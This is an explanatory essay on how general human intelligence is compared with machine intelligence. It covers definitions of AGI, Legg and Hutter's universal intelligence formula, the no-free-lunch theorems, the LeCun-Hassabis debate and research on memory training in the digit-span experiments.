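# Partial and general intelligence in humans and machines: how far human thinking generalises, and what more general machines could discover

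## What "general" can mean when said of intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out many different kinds of task, including kinds for which neither evolution nor a programmer prepared the learner. The standard example is human beings, who evolved to find food and keep track of their neighbours. One person can learn to play the piano and solve problems in linear algebra within a few years, while chimpanzees do neither. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a machine with a similarly wide ability to learn artificial general intelligence (AGI).

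People cannot learn everything. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) notes that they struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, plan badly beyond a few years, and can hardly solve puzzles in four dimensions at all. Human intelligence looks partly general, in that people can do a wide range of tasks but cannot do whole classes of others, or can do them only after a great deal of practice. If so, people may have missed some discoveries because of the way human minds work. What a more general machine could find that people cannot depends a good deal on what "general" means, and the word covers several questions that are easy to confuse.

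### Three questions under one word

Psychologists want to know why some people do better than others across many tests. Their usual answer involves the g factor, a statistical factor that captures the tendency of people who score well on one mental test to score well on others. Someone who compares humans with chimpanzees, or one program with another, wants to know how wide a range of tasks each can learn. A mathematician can ask whether any system, however it is designed, could handle every task.

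Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Chollet, an AI researcher who was at Google when he wrote the paper, illustrates this with physical fitness. If a large group of people is tested on sprints, swimming and sit-ups, the results will correlate, and statistical analysis will find a general factor of fitness. That doesn't mean the human body can handle any physical task. It would fail on the surface of Venus and in nearly all of the rest of the universe. Intelligence tests have the same limitation, because their designers include only tasks that people can do. A species could therefore show a strong g factor whether its abilities were broad or rather narrow. AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the psychologists' work, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

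### From cat pictures to any task in the universe

Chollet grades the range of tasks a system can do by its generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game has none, because no position can be new to it. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task. For example, an image classifier trained on many labelled photographs can tell cats from dogs in photographs that were not in the training set. Broad generalisation covers a whole family of related tasks without further human help, including situations that the builders did not foresee. Chollet's examples are a car that needs no human driver and a household robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation is the ability to take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract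 features with earlier ones. In 2019 he placed only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, at that level, and he doubted that any AI system had reached even broad generalisation.

He also asks whose experience should count. A program may cope with a situation that is new to it only because its programmer anticipated it, and in that case the foresight is the programmer's. A stricter test requires the situation to be new to the programmer as well. Humans pass this test too, since people today handle situations that none of their ancestors met.

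Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation across tasks that fit within human experience, which he calls "general" only "in a limited sense". In one of his examples, people shown a small set of points on a map can find a nearly shortest tour through all of them by eye. Asked for the longest tour, they do worse than a crude rule that always moves to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look similar, but only finding a short route resembles anything our ancestors had to do on foot.

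Beyond generality he describes a further step, universality, which would cover any task that someone could practically tackle in our universe. He does not think this is a reasonable goal for AI. He thinks one has to choose a range of tasks before building or measuring anything, and he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to such a range.

### One score over all environments

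Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the opposite course and tried to define intelligence on a single absolute scale that would apply to people, animals and machines alike. They boiled a large number of informal definitions down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned that phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

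The agent, $\pi$, is anything that picks its next action based on the history so far, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, $\mu$, such as a game, returns an observation and a reward after each action. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.

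The weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, depends on the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(\mu)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while an irregular string of the same length almost never has a short program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. The sum ($\sum$) of the weighted rewards over all environments is the agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$ (the Greek letter upsilon).

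Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very high expected reward at chess. But chess has a fairly long description and so a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten this learner repeats the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but its $\Upsilon$ is higher than Deep Blue's because almost every environment has some simple regularity that it can exploit with such a table.

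The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers but gives 58 as the next one, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter take this to show that a preference for simplicity is part of what people already mean by intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) credits them with a conscientious attempt at a definition but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the mathematics.

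The measure is also hard to use in practice. Nobody can compute $K$ in general, only approximate it, and AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, can't be run either. $K$ also depends on the choice of reference machine (roughly, the programming language), and Legg and Hutter concede that a different choice can reverse the ranking of two agents. They could only speculate about how people would score. Much of the brain is specialised for signals from the human senses, so a person's universal intelligence might not be that high compared with some learning algorithms. They knew of no experiment that would settle the question.

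### Why no learner wins on every task

Legg and Hutter weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them, so no equal weighting exists. A deeper reason is the no-free-lunch theorem from the 1990s, which shows that if all possible tasks count equally, all learners perform equally well on average.

Suppose there are three kinds of berry, red, blue and white, and each is either safe to eat ("yes") or not ("no"). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. A learner finds out about the red and blue berries and has to guess about the white. If both were safe, two of the eight rules remain, one in which the white berry is safe and one in which it is not, so any guess is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The same is true whatever the first two labels are. The table follows two learners through all eight rules, one that expects the white berry to be like the blue one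 and one that expects the opposite.

| Red | Blue | White | Guess "same as blue" | Guess "opposite of blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

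Each learner scores four out of eight, and so would any cleverer one. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a fuller version in which someone predicts, on three mornings in a row, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method is perfect in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in another three, and is wrong every time in the last.

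Some systems could still be much more general than others, because treating all eight rules as equally likely amounts to assuming that experience teaches nothing. After a million safe berries, the next would still be as likely to be unsafe as safe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this assumption describes a world where learning is impossible, and that nobody has given a good reason to think ours is such a world. They keep the weaker claim, which needs no equal weighting, that any method working from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. This rules out a learner that succeeds wherever success is possible.

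There is also evidence that the tasks people care about are far from evenly spread. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that almost no dataset drawn at random can be compressed, whereas real datasets compress very well. They also trained neural networks designed for recognising images on tables of data, such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged as images. The networks still generalised, though the tables look nothing like photographs. Their explanation is that real data from quite different fields share a bias towards simple structure, and that neural networks have a similar bias.

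In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020), who proved the original theorem, denies that he ever recommended the equal weighting. He also cautions, in a point his critics tend to skip, that showing real tasks are unevenly distributed does not tell anyone which learner to use. A learner does well to the extent that its built-in assumptions match the actual distribution of tasks, and he thinks people who argue from complexity have merely assumed one particular distribution. The same objection applies to the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula.

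A prior is an assumption that a learner has before it sees any data on the task, and on this account priors make learning possible. Chollet says this of human priors, such as the expectation that the world consists of solid objects that do not vanish. The theorem rules out a best learner for all conceivable rules, but it leaves open how much of the structure in our own universe fits human priors badly. Any advantage a more general machine had over people in discovery would lie in finding that structure.

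### AGI, human-level AI and the systems that exist

Human-level AI is a machine that matches people on the tasks people do. AGI, in the broad sense of a machine with wide-ranging ability to learn and reason, is a different idea, and a machine could be either one without being the other. It could learn a very wide variety of things but do each of them worse than an average adult. A different machine could equal people at every human task and share all their blind spots, including their difficulty with four-dimensional puzzles. That machine would be very useful and might work much faster than any person, but it would not be more general than people.

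Much of the field uses one term, AGI, for both generality and human-level ability. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AGI is shorthand for a system of roughly median human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using adapted versions of psychological tests made for people, it scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%. Some scales treat generality as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed because an earlier scheme had only "narrow" and "general". Its top level, "fully general", still means the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

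Human tasks are an attractive measure of generality because people know what they are and care about them. Chollet defends this measure by arguing that human-relevant tasks are the only range anyone can now meaningfully assess. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that there is no agreed list of tasks and no standard human, and that human competence is itself an adaptation to a narrow set of conditions. (The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagree about whether human intelligence should be called "general" at all.) As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) puts it, performance "is only as general as the task set". The party claiming generality usually picks the set, so it can choose tasks that favour its claim.

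OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 showed why the definition of "general" matters. The company's charter defines AGI by whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the model met that definition. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". A test based on paid work cannot show whether a system can learn things that people cannot.

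A specialised system is a program built or trained for one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. The chess machine Deep Blue was one. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess had been altered, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until people reworked it. Learning from data does not by itself remove this limitation. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, yet it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet reports that ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

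A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, and often further by trial and reward. One such model can write software, discuss a medical case and work on a mathematical problem. That breadth might come from a general ability to learn, or from the enormous number of familiar tasks in its training data, and a list of what the model can do does not show which. The kind of system also matters for claims about discovery. A protein predictor that finds a useful molecule is evidence of what narrow tools can do with good data in one field, but we learn very little from it about what wider reasoning would add.

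## The scrambled optic nerve and the chess champion: are humans general?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks people are specialised animals who wrongly believe themselves to be general. "There is no such thing as general intelligence", he said in December 2025 on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

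LeCun's three main arguments for his view are that the brain's wiring suits only one kind of world, that no brain could hold more than a minute fraction of all possible rules, and that people are bad at chess. Some are much stronger than others.

### A nerve with its fibres shuffled

In an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun described a thought experiment in which someone cuts a newborn's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and inserts a device that randomly rearranges their signals. The arrangement never changes, so the nerve still carries everything the eye picks up, and anyone who knew the arrangement could undo it. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

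His reason is the layout of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Neurons there connect mainly to their neighbours. This works well because two neighbouring points in a scene usually belong to the same object, and a sharp difference between them probably marks an edge. After the shuffle, signals from neighbouring points would arrive far apart in the cortex, with no connection between them. The wiring of the visual system therefore contains a prior about how the world looks.

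Nobody has tried this on a child, but some experiments come close. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported on ferrets in which surgery soon after birth had led fibres from the eye to grow into the brain's hearing pathway. The ferrets responded to light arriving by this route as something seen rather than heard, though they made out less fine detail than through the normal pathway. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues reported an experiment in which blind volunteers sat in a chair with 400 vibrating points that reproduced a television camera's picture on their backs. With practice, the volunteers recognised objects and faces.

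These results count against the idea that each part of the brain can do only one job. A forum essay, *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, stresses how consistently the same regions handle the same functions, and argues that each region probably has its own wiring suited to its function. The ferret experiment suggests that some of this consistency comes from which signals arrive where. But both experiments kept the spatial layout of the signals intact. The ferrets' hearing cortex formed an orderly map of the eye, and the points on the volunteers' backs had the same arrangement as the picture. The experiments show that a brain can accept a familiar layout through an unfamiliar channel, so they don't contradict LeCun's prediction about a scrambled layout.

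A computer program, however, can unscramble the picture. In 2007 Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues considered images whose pixels had been shuffled in a fixed but unknown way. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so two pixels that brighten and darken together across many images were probably close to each other. The researchers could recover the rough positions of about a thousand pixels from about a thousand images. A million fibres would form about 500 billion pairs, far fewer than the connections in a human brain, usually estimated at 100 trillion or more. The difficulty in LeCun's example therefore lies in where the connections run, not in how many there are.

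A learner with no assumptions about images can therefore still learn to see, but it needs more data. The usual design for image recognition, the convolutional network, which LeCun helped to invent, processes one small patch at a time and applies the same test everywhere in the picture. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared such networks with the vision transformer, a design with fewer built-in assumptions. When they trained both on about 1.3 million images, the transformer was a few percentage points less accurate. With 14 million images the gap mostly closed, and with 300 million the transformer came out ahead. With fewer assumptions, the transformer thus needed at least ten times as many examples to catch up. Learning from scrambled pictures would need even more, because the transformer received its images in small squares of neighbouring pixels.

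So LeCun is right that human vision is specialised, but the specialisation is broad, because nearly every natural scene has the local structure that suits the cortex. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, cites work by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, who trace the success of neural networks partly to physics. They argue that data from the natural world have symmetries and mostly local interactions, and that networks suit such data. The image networks that Goldblum and colleagues trained on tables of data also suggest that a preference for local structure need not limit a learner to pictures.

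The argument is also about eyesight, so it is only weak evidence about the limits of human reasoning. The researchers worked out how to unscramble the pixels even though they could not have seen through a scrambled optic nerve themselves.

### Counting the rules that a brain could hold

In his second argument, LeCun treats each fibre of the optic nerve as either on or off and asks how many yes/no rules are possible for the whole set. A rule assigns "yes" to some patterns of signals and "no" to the rest, such as "this is a cat".

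Two on/off inputs can form four patterns: both off, only the first on, only the second on, and both on. A rule has to give an answer for each pattern, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. Three inputs form eight patterns and allow 2⁸ = 256 rules. In general, *n* inputs form $2^n$ patterns and allow $2^{2^n}$ rules. (In the interview LeCun gives the number of rules on a million inputs as two to the power of one million. That is the number of patterns, and the number of rules is far larger, so the slip understates his case.)

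Suppose a brain could store 10¹⁵ bits, a generous round figure that allows several bits for every connection. Since each bit has two states, the whole memory has $2^{10^{15}}$ possible states. Two brains in exactly the same state would answer every question the same way, so the memory can specify at most $2^{10^{15}}$ different rules.

Fifty on/off inputs are already too many for it. They form 2⁵⁰ patterns, which is about 1.126 × 10¹⁵, so the number of possible rules is

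$$2^{2^{50}} \approx 2^{1.126 \times 10^{15}} > 2^{10^{15}}.$$

For every rule on fifty inputs that this brain could hold, there are at least 2 to the power of about 126 trillion that it could not. Even an eight-by-eight-pixel black-and-white picture has 64 inputs, and the optic nerve has a million.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* when they write that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. They are right, but the limit applies to every physical machine. Doubling a machine's memory makes room for only one more input. A computer with a million times the memory of the imagined brain could hold any rule on 69 inputs, compared with the brain's 49. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe stored one bit, together they could hold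 any rule on a picture of 16 by 16 pixels, but not on one of 17 by 17.

The count therefore shows that no physical system is universal. It does not distinguish people from computers or chimpanzees, because all of them can hold almost none of the possible rules.

The count also has very little bearing on the rules anyone would want to learn, because almost all the rules it includes have no pattern. They belong to the same world without regularities that is assumed in the no-free-lunch theorem.

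LeCun answers that people think of themselves as general because they can't imagine the tasks that lie outside their comprehension. His example is a gas in a closed container. Physicists describe it by its pressure, volume and temperature, while a full description would give the position and momentum of every molecule. They call the missing information entropy, and the energy that goes with it heat. LeCun thinks there may well be strong structure in how the molecules move that people aren't equipped to perceive.

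If there is a lot of structure of this kind, a more general machine could discover things people would never have looked for. But LeCun gives no evidence that such structure exists, and counting can't supply any. He would need an example of a regularity that a machine had found and that people could not have found by their own methods.

### Magnus Carlsen and the Turing machine

Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human chess player of all time. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he is good at chess only compared with other people. With modern computers, it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than he does, so they consider chess an easy problem that humans are bad at. They think judging chess players by human standards leads people to overlook this.

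LeCun attributes the weakness to limited memory. A chess program follows each legal move, each reply to it, and so on. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each player means about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, lines of play. Three moves ahead for each player gives 1.8 billion. People cannot keep track of even a small fraction of these lines, so they rely on recognising patterns and examine a few promising ones. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun made the same point at a conference in India in February 2026 and added route planning and equation solving to the list of things people do badly.

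This argument mixes up how well people do a task with how many tasks they can learn. Losing to a computer shows that people have a low ceiling at chess, and a low ceiling at many things would matter. But Carlsen learned chess as well as at least one language and everything else he knows, while a standard chess program can learn neither a language nor draughts. Goldfeder and colleagues argue similarly that asking an educated person to play chess like a grandmaster, or to compose like Beethoven, exposes the hubris of calling human intelligence general. Most people who take up the piano play it badly, but humans still have a wide range because almost anyone can learn to play a bit of everything.

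Hassabis replied in this spirit. He finds it amazing that people invented chess and the rest of civilisation, "from science to 747s", using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun's idea of intelligence seems to favour Hassabis. In May 2026, LeCun cited a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Humans fit that description, since they evolved on the savannah and later worked out how to build aircraft.

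Hassabis's more technical objection was that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's term for success across all computable environments. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kind of data it learns from. But he thinks a system is general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain qualifies because it is approximately a Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation a programmable computer can. Elon Musk publicly took Hassabis's side.

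This is partly right. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper could carry out every step of any chess program by hand, and would play exactly as well as the program. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who needed one minute for each position would take about 380 years, without sleep, to do what it did in one second.

LeCun and his co-authors answered along these lines in their 2026 paper. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but say it would not matter if they were, because real people have finite memory, time and attention. Their argument is the stronger one here, because it makes little sense to count a task among those a person can do if it would take them longer than a lifetime.

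The Turing machine standard is also too easy to meet. A 1980s home computer with an endless supply of disks would pass, and no one would call it generally intelligent. Hassabis uses a different standard for AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him defining it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". He also said in the exchange that AI foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, are approximate Turing machines, as brains are. Yet a month later at Davos, according to Fortune (2026), he said that AGI might still need one or two breakthroughs. He listed learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and stronger reasoning and planning. None of these would be missing if generality depended only on what a system could compute in unlimited time.

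Almost anything programmable is therefore general by Hassabis's standard, and nothing physical is general by LeCun's count of possible rules. Neither helps to compare a person with a chess program, since both pass Hassabis's test and fail LeCun's. The person and the program differ in how much they can learn in a realistic time from a realistic amount of experience.

### What other agents can learn

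Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls an agent general in his 2020 paper only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this test, one skill that some machine or animal can learn and people can't would show that people are not general.

Yampolskiy begins by imagining a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The makers explain that most people would fail too. The customer would probably feel cheated, and Yampolskiy uses the example to show that a human-level machine and a general one are different things.

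Yampolskiy's examples of skills that people lack come from specialised systems that already existed in 2020. Programs could estimate a person's face from a voice recording or from DNA, recover a password from the sound of typing, and predict from a photograph of the back of the eye whether a person smokes. Other systems used a light bulb or a hard drive as a microphone. He classes all of these as abilities that people without computers cannot learn efficiently. He also notes that human abilities don't even include all those of other animals, because people can't learn to speak animal "languages".

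The list supports the point but doesn't quite prove it. Yampolskiy describes no experiment in which anyone tried to teach people these skills, and the fact that nobody has a skill is weaker evidence than a failed attempt to learn it. He proposes filling this gap by estimating how fast an average person works through a learning task, then showing that 120 years would not be enough to finish it while a computer needs only seconds. But people often don't have to learn the same way machines do, which weakens the argument. The ordinary players who beat OpenAI Five, for example, had practised far less than the program had.

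Yampolskiy's definition is also so strict that perhaps nothing could meet it. Even the weaker reading of the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that does. Yampolskiy thinks an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. But choosing the right algorithm for a new task depends on data, so the theorem applies to that choice too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI and its dangers for more than two decades, holds a middle position. He accepts that people are not perfectly general, since they find it easier to learn to walk than to learn calculus, although calculus is objectively a much simpler problem. He also accepts that no mind could be perfectly general. As an example, suppose someone picks a long random string of characters and computes its hash, a kind of fingerprint that is easy to make from the string but, if the method is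 secure, practically impossible to reverse. A tiny program that contains the string can output it when given the hash, but no intelligence that fits inside the physical universe could work it out independently.

Some small programs can solve problems that a vast intelligence can't, so no system is perfectly general. Yudkowsky thinks it is still remarkable how much more people can learn than chimpanzees, and that cases like this don't show otherwise. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and the human brain is only about three times as large. Yet people worked out special relativity and built skyscrapers without an evolved instinct for either. Beavers are born with an instinct for building dams and bees with one for building hives, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside it.

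Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that very different tasks have a lot of mental work in common. If sailing a ship and forging an anvil shared nothing, it would be a strange coincidence that people are better than chimpanzees at both. He suspects that they share skills such as planning in stages and correcting one's movements while making them.

I think it is reasonable to question how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from differences between individual minds. No one person invented the skyscraper, and a child who grew up without language or teaching would not get far in learning relativity. Some of the gap must come from what people pass on to each other. But chimpanzees raised and taught by people do not learn algebra either, so individual humans and chimpanzees still differ considerably in what they can learn.

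Some writers define general intelligence by the human case. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the view that humans are "paradigm examples of general intelligence", while a pocket calculator lacks it however well it calculates. Goldfeder and colleagues call this sort of reasoning circular, since it defines generality by what humans do and then finds that humans have it. But the calculator cannot learn anything, which is a good reason to deny it generality whether or not humans have it.

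### Why there is no single ranking

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that there is a scale for measuring how general people are. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call an intelligence more general when the range of goals and environments is broader. But there are a great many goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to sort them into types or to decide how much each type should count. One formula could give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula could give it a very different score.

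As an example with invented scores, suppose that holding a conversation, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and playing chess are each scored out of ten.

| | Conversation | Cooking | Chess | Total, equal weights | Total, chess counted four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 8 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 24 |
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Chimpanzee | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The person scores higher overall than the chess program if all three tasks count equally, and lower if chess counts four times as much. Arithmetic cannot determine which weighting is right. But the person scores higher than the chimpanzee under any weighting, because the chimpanzee scores lower on every task.

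Real comparisons are a bit messier. A chimpanzee climbs trees better than almost any person, so it would come first on a test made up mostly of climbing. But the lack of a single scale does not make every comparison arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". One can accept their view and still agree with Yudkowsky that people are far more general than chimpanzees, but one can't say how many times more general.

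Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same idea to humans. People can achieve their goals only in a small range of places, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea, in interstellar space or inside the Earth's crust. They can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A dolphin that judged people by their performance in the sea would think poorly of them, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is just as unfair to judge a machine only by the tasks that people favour.

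One of their supporting arguments is weaker. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have several separate kinds of ability, and say that different intellectual skills correlate poorly. The g factor counts against this, at least in people. But their main point does not depend on Gardner, because even a strong correlation among people would not show that the same skills go together in other species or in machines. A language model can score above the human average on an IQ test and still fail at something that any adult finds easy.

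They call machine intelligence "strange" for this reason. They conclude that a ridiculous mistake does not show that a system lacks broad ability, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it, and that a brilliant result on one kind of task does not show that a system has it. Likewise, Carlsen's losses to computers at chess are almost no evidence of how general people are.

### Specialists, or one learner that can become any of them

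Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the field should give up AGI as its goal. They think a good goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that the usual definitions of AGI fail this test. They consider Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well across every computable environment. They find definitions based on a well-educated adult inconsistent because these treat a human range of abilities as "general". They also argue that OpenAI's definition, which is based on paid work, would need tests for an ever-growing list of tasks.

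They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) instead. An SAI system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly the system acquires a new skill. They leave open what counts as useful, which is a real gap because it determines which tasks the system has to learn.

The paper's other main claim is that specialists beat generalists, or, in its slogan, that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. One argument is that when a fixed amount of energy is divided among more and more tasks, the amount for each shrinks towards zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do them better. The paper also draws on ecology, where an organism with traits for many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. In machine learning,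 training one model on several tasks can make it worse at each of them if the tasks pull it in different directions, an effect called negative transfer. The paper's main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which owed its success to a design and training data chosen for that problem.

The argument about energy rests on the assumption that the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose each of 100 tasks needs 90 units of effort on shared groundwork, such as learning a language or how objects behave, and 10 units on the task itself. A hundred specialists would need 100 × (90 + 10) = 10,000 units in total. One learner that did the groundwork once would need 90 + (100 × 10) = 1,090. If the groundwork took only 1 unit and the tasks interfered with each other, the specialists would need less effort than the generalist. So whether a generalist is more efficient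 depends on how much real tasks share, and we can't work that out from the no-free-lunch theorem.

The paper concedes much of this. It accepts that training on several tasks can help when they share structure. It notes that some large models send each question to a specialised part of the network, and says that a single system might match a protein specialist if it became specialised inside. It also accepts what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods which use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. But it argues that although engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a good predictor, the predictor will still gain from working on nothing else.

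I think the best reply is that SAI would itself be an extremely general learner, and the specialists would be its products. A system that can quickly become better than people at anything people do, and at useful things beyond that, would have a wider range than a machine that merely matched an average adult, which is what many people mean by AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to Chollet's, but that, unlike him, they refuse to call this ability to learn "general" and don't want to measure progress against people. Some of the dispute is therefore about the word "general". A commenter in the forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* had already said this about LeCun, who expects machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent and yet insists that there is no such thing as AGI.

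The paper's reply is that words matter when they name the goal of a field. If researchers believe humans are general, they may try to copy humans and so not look for abilities that humans lack. This is a fair point, and it matters a great deal for discovery.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for board games, provides evidence for both sides. The same learning method, given only the rules, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and beat the strongest program of the day in each. This seems to support the case for generality, because the programs it beat in chess and shogi contained years of human work on one game. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that played chess could not play Go. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the work as a case where a "general" method succeeded by exploiting strong structure in one family of tasks. All three games have fixed rules,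 two players and a board that both can see in full, so AlphaZero's success does not show that the same method would work on a disease or a new material, where nobody can give the learner a complete list of the rules.

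## The student who learned to recall 79 digits: how far practice carries over

People learn chess and Go with the same brain, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. Even so, practice can greatly improve one of a person's skills and do almost nothing for the others. Psychologists have found this in more than a century of research on whether practising one skill helps with others, or whether hard mental exercise makes people cleverer in general.

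### From seven digits to 79

In 1978 Steve Faloon, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, took a paid job repeating numbers. For about an hour a day, two to five days a week, an experimenter read him random digits, one per second, and he tried to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. A person's memory span is the length of list they can repeat correctly about half the time, and for most people it is around seven digits.

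Faloon started at seven digits too. On the fourth day he could recall eight or nine, and he told Anders Ericsson, one of the two psychologists running the experiment, that this seemed to be his limit. Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that Faloon got 11 right on the fifth day. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by Ericsson, his colleague William Chase and Faloon, reports that Faloon's span had reached 79 digits after more than 230 hours of practice. The laboratory's other reports give different figures because he kept improving. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) gives 70 after 18 months, and his best before the experiment ended was 82.

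Faloon was a very good long-distance runner, and from the fifth day he turned groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups, such as 896, can't be times because the second digit is too big, so he remembered 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6. He remembered 1943 as a year near the end of the Second World War. According to *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980), after six months he was coding 95% of the digits he heard, mostly as running times.

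Faloon needed more than the code to reach 79 digits. If he could hold seven items, and each was now a group of up to four digits, his span should have stopped at 28. In practice the limit is lower. Another volunteer, who coded digits as dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became 3:42 in the afternoon of 3 September 1965, got stuck at about 18 digits, or four groups, and eventually gave up. Faloon had trouble at 18 too, but he got past it by deciding before each list how he would arrange the groups. At first he used two groups of four digits followed by two groups of three, and repeated the last few digits to himself. Later he combined groups into larger groups, and those into still larger ones, so that he never had to keep more than about four things in order at any level.

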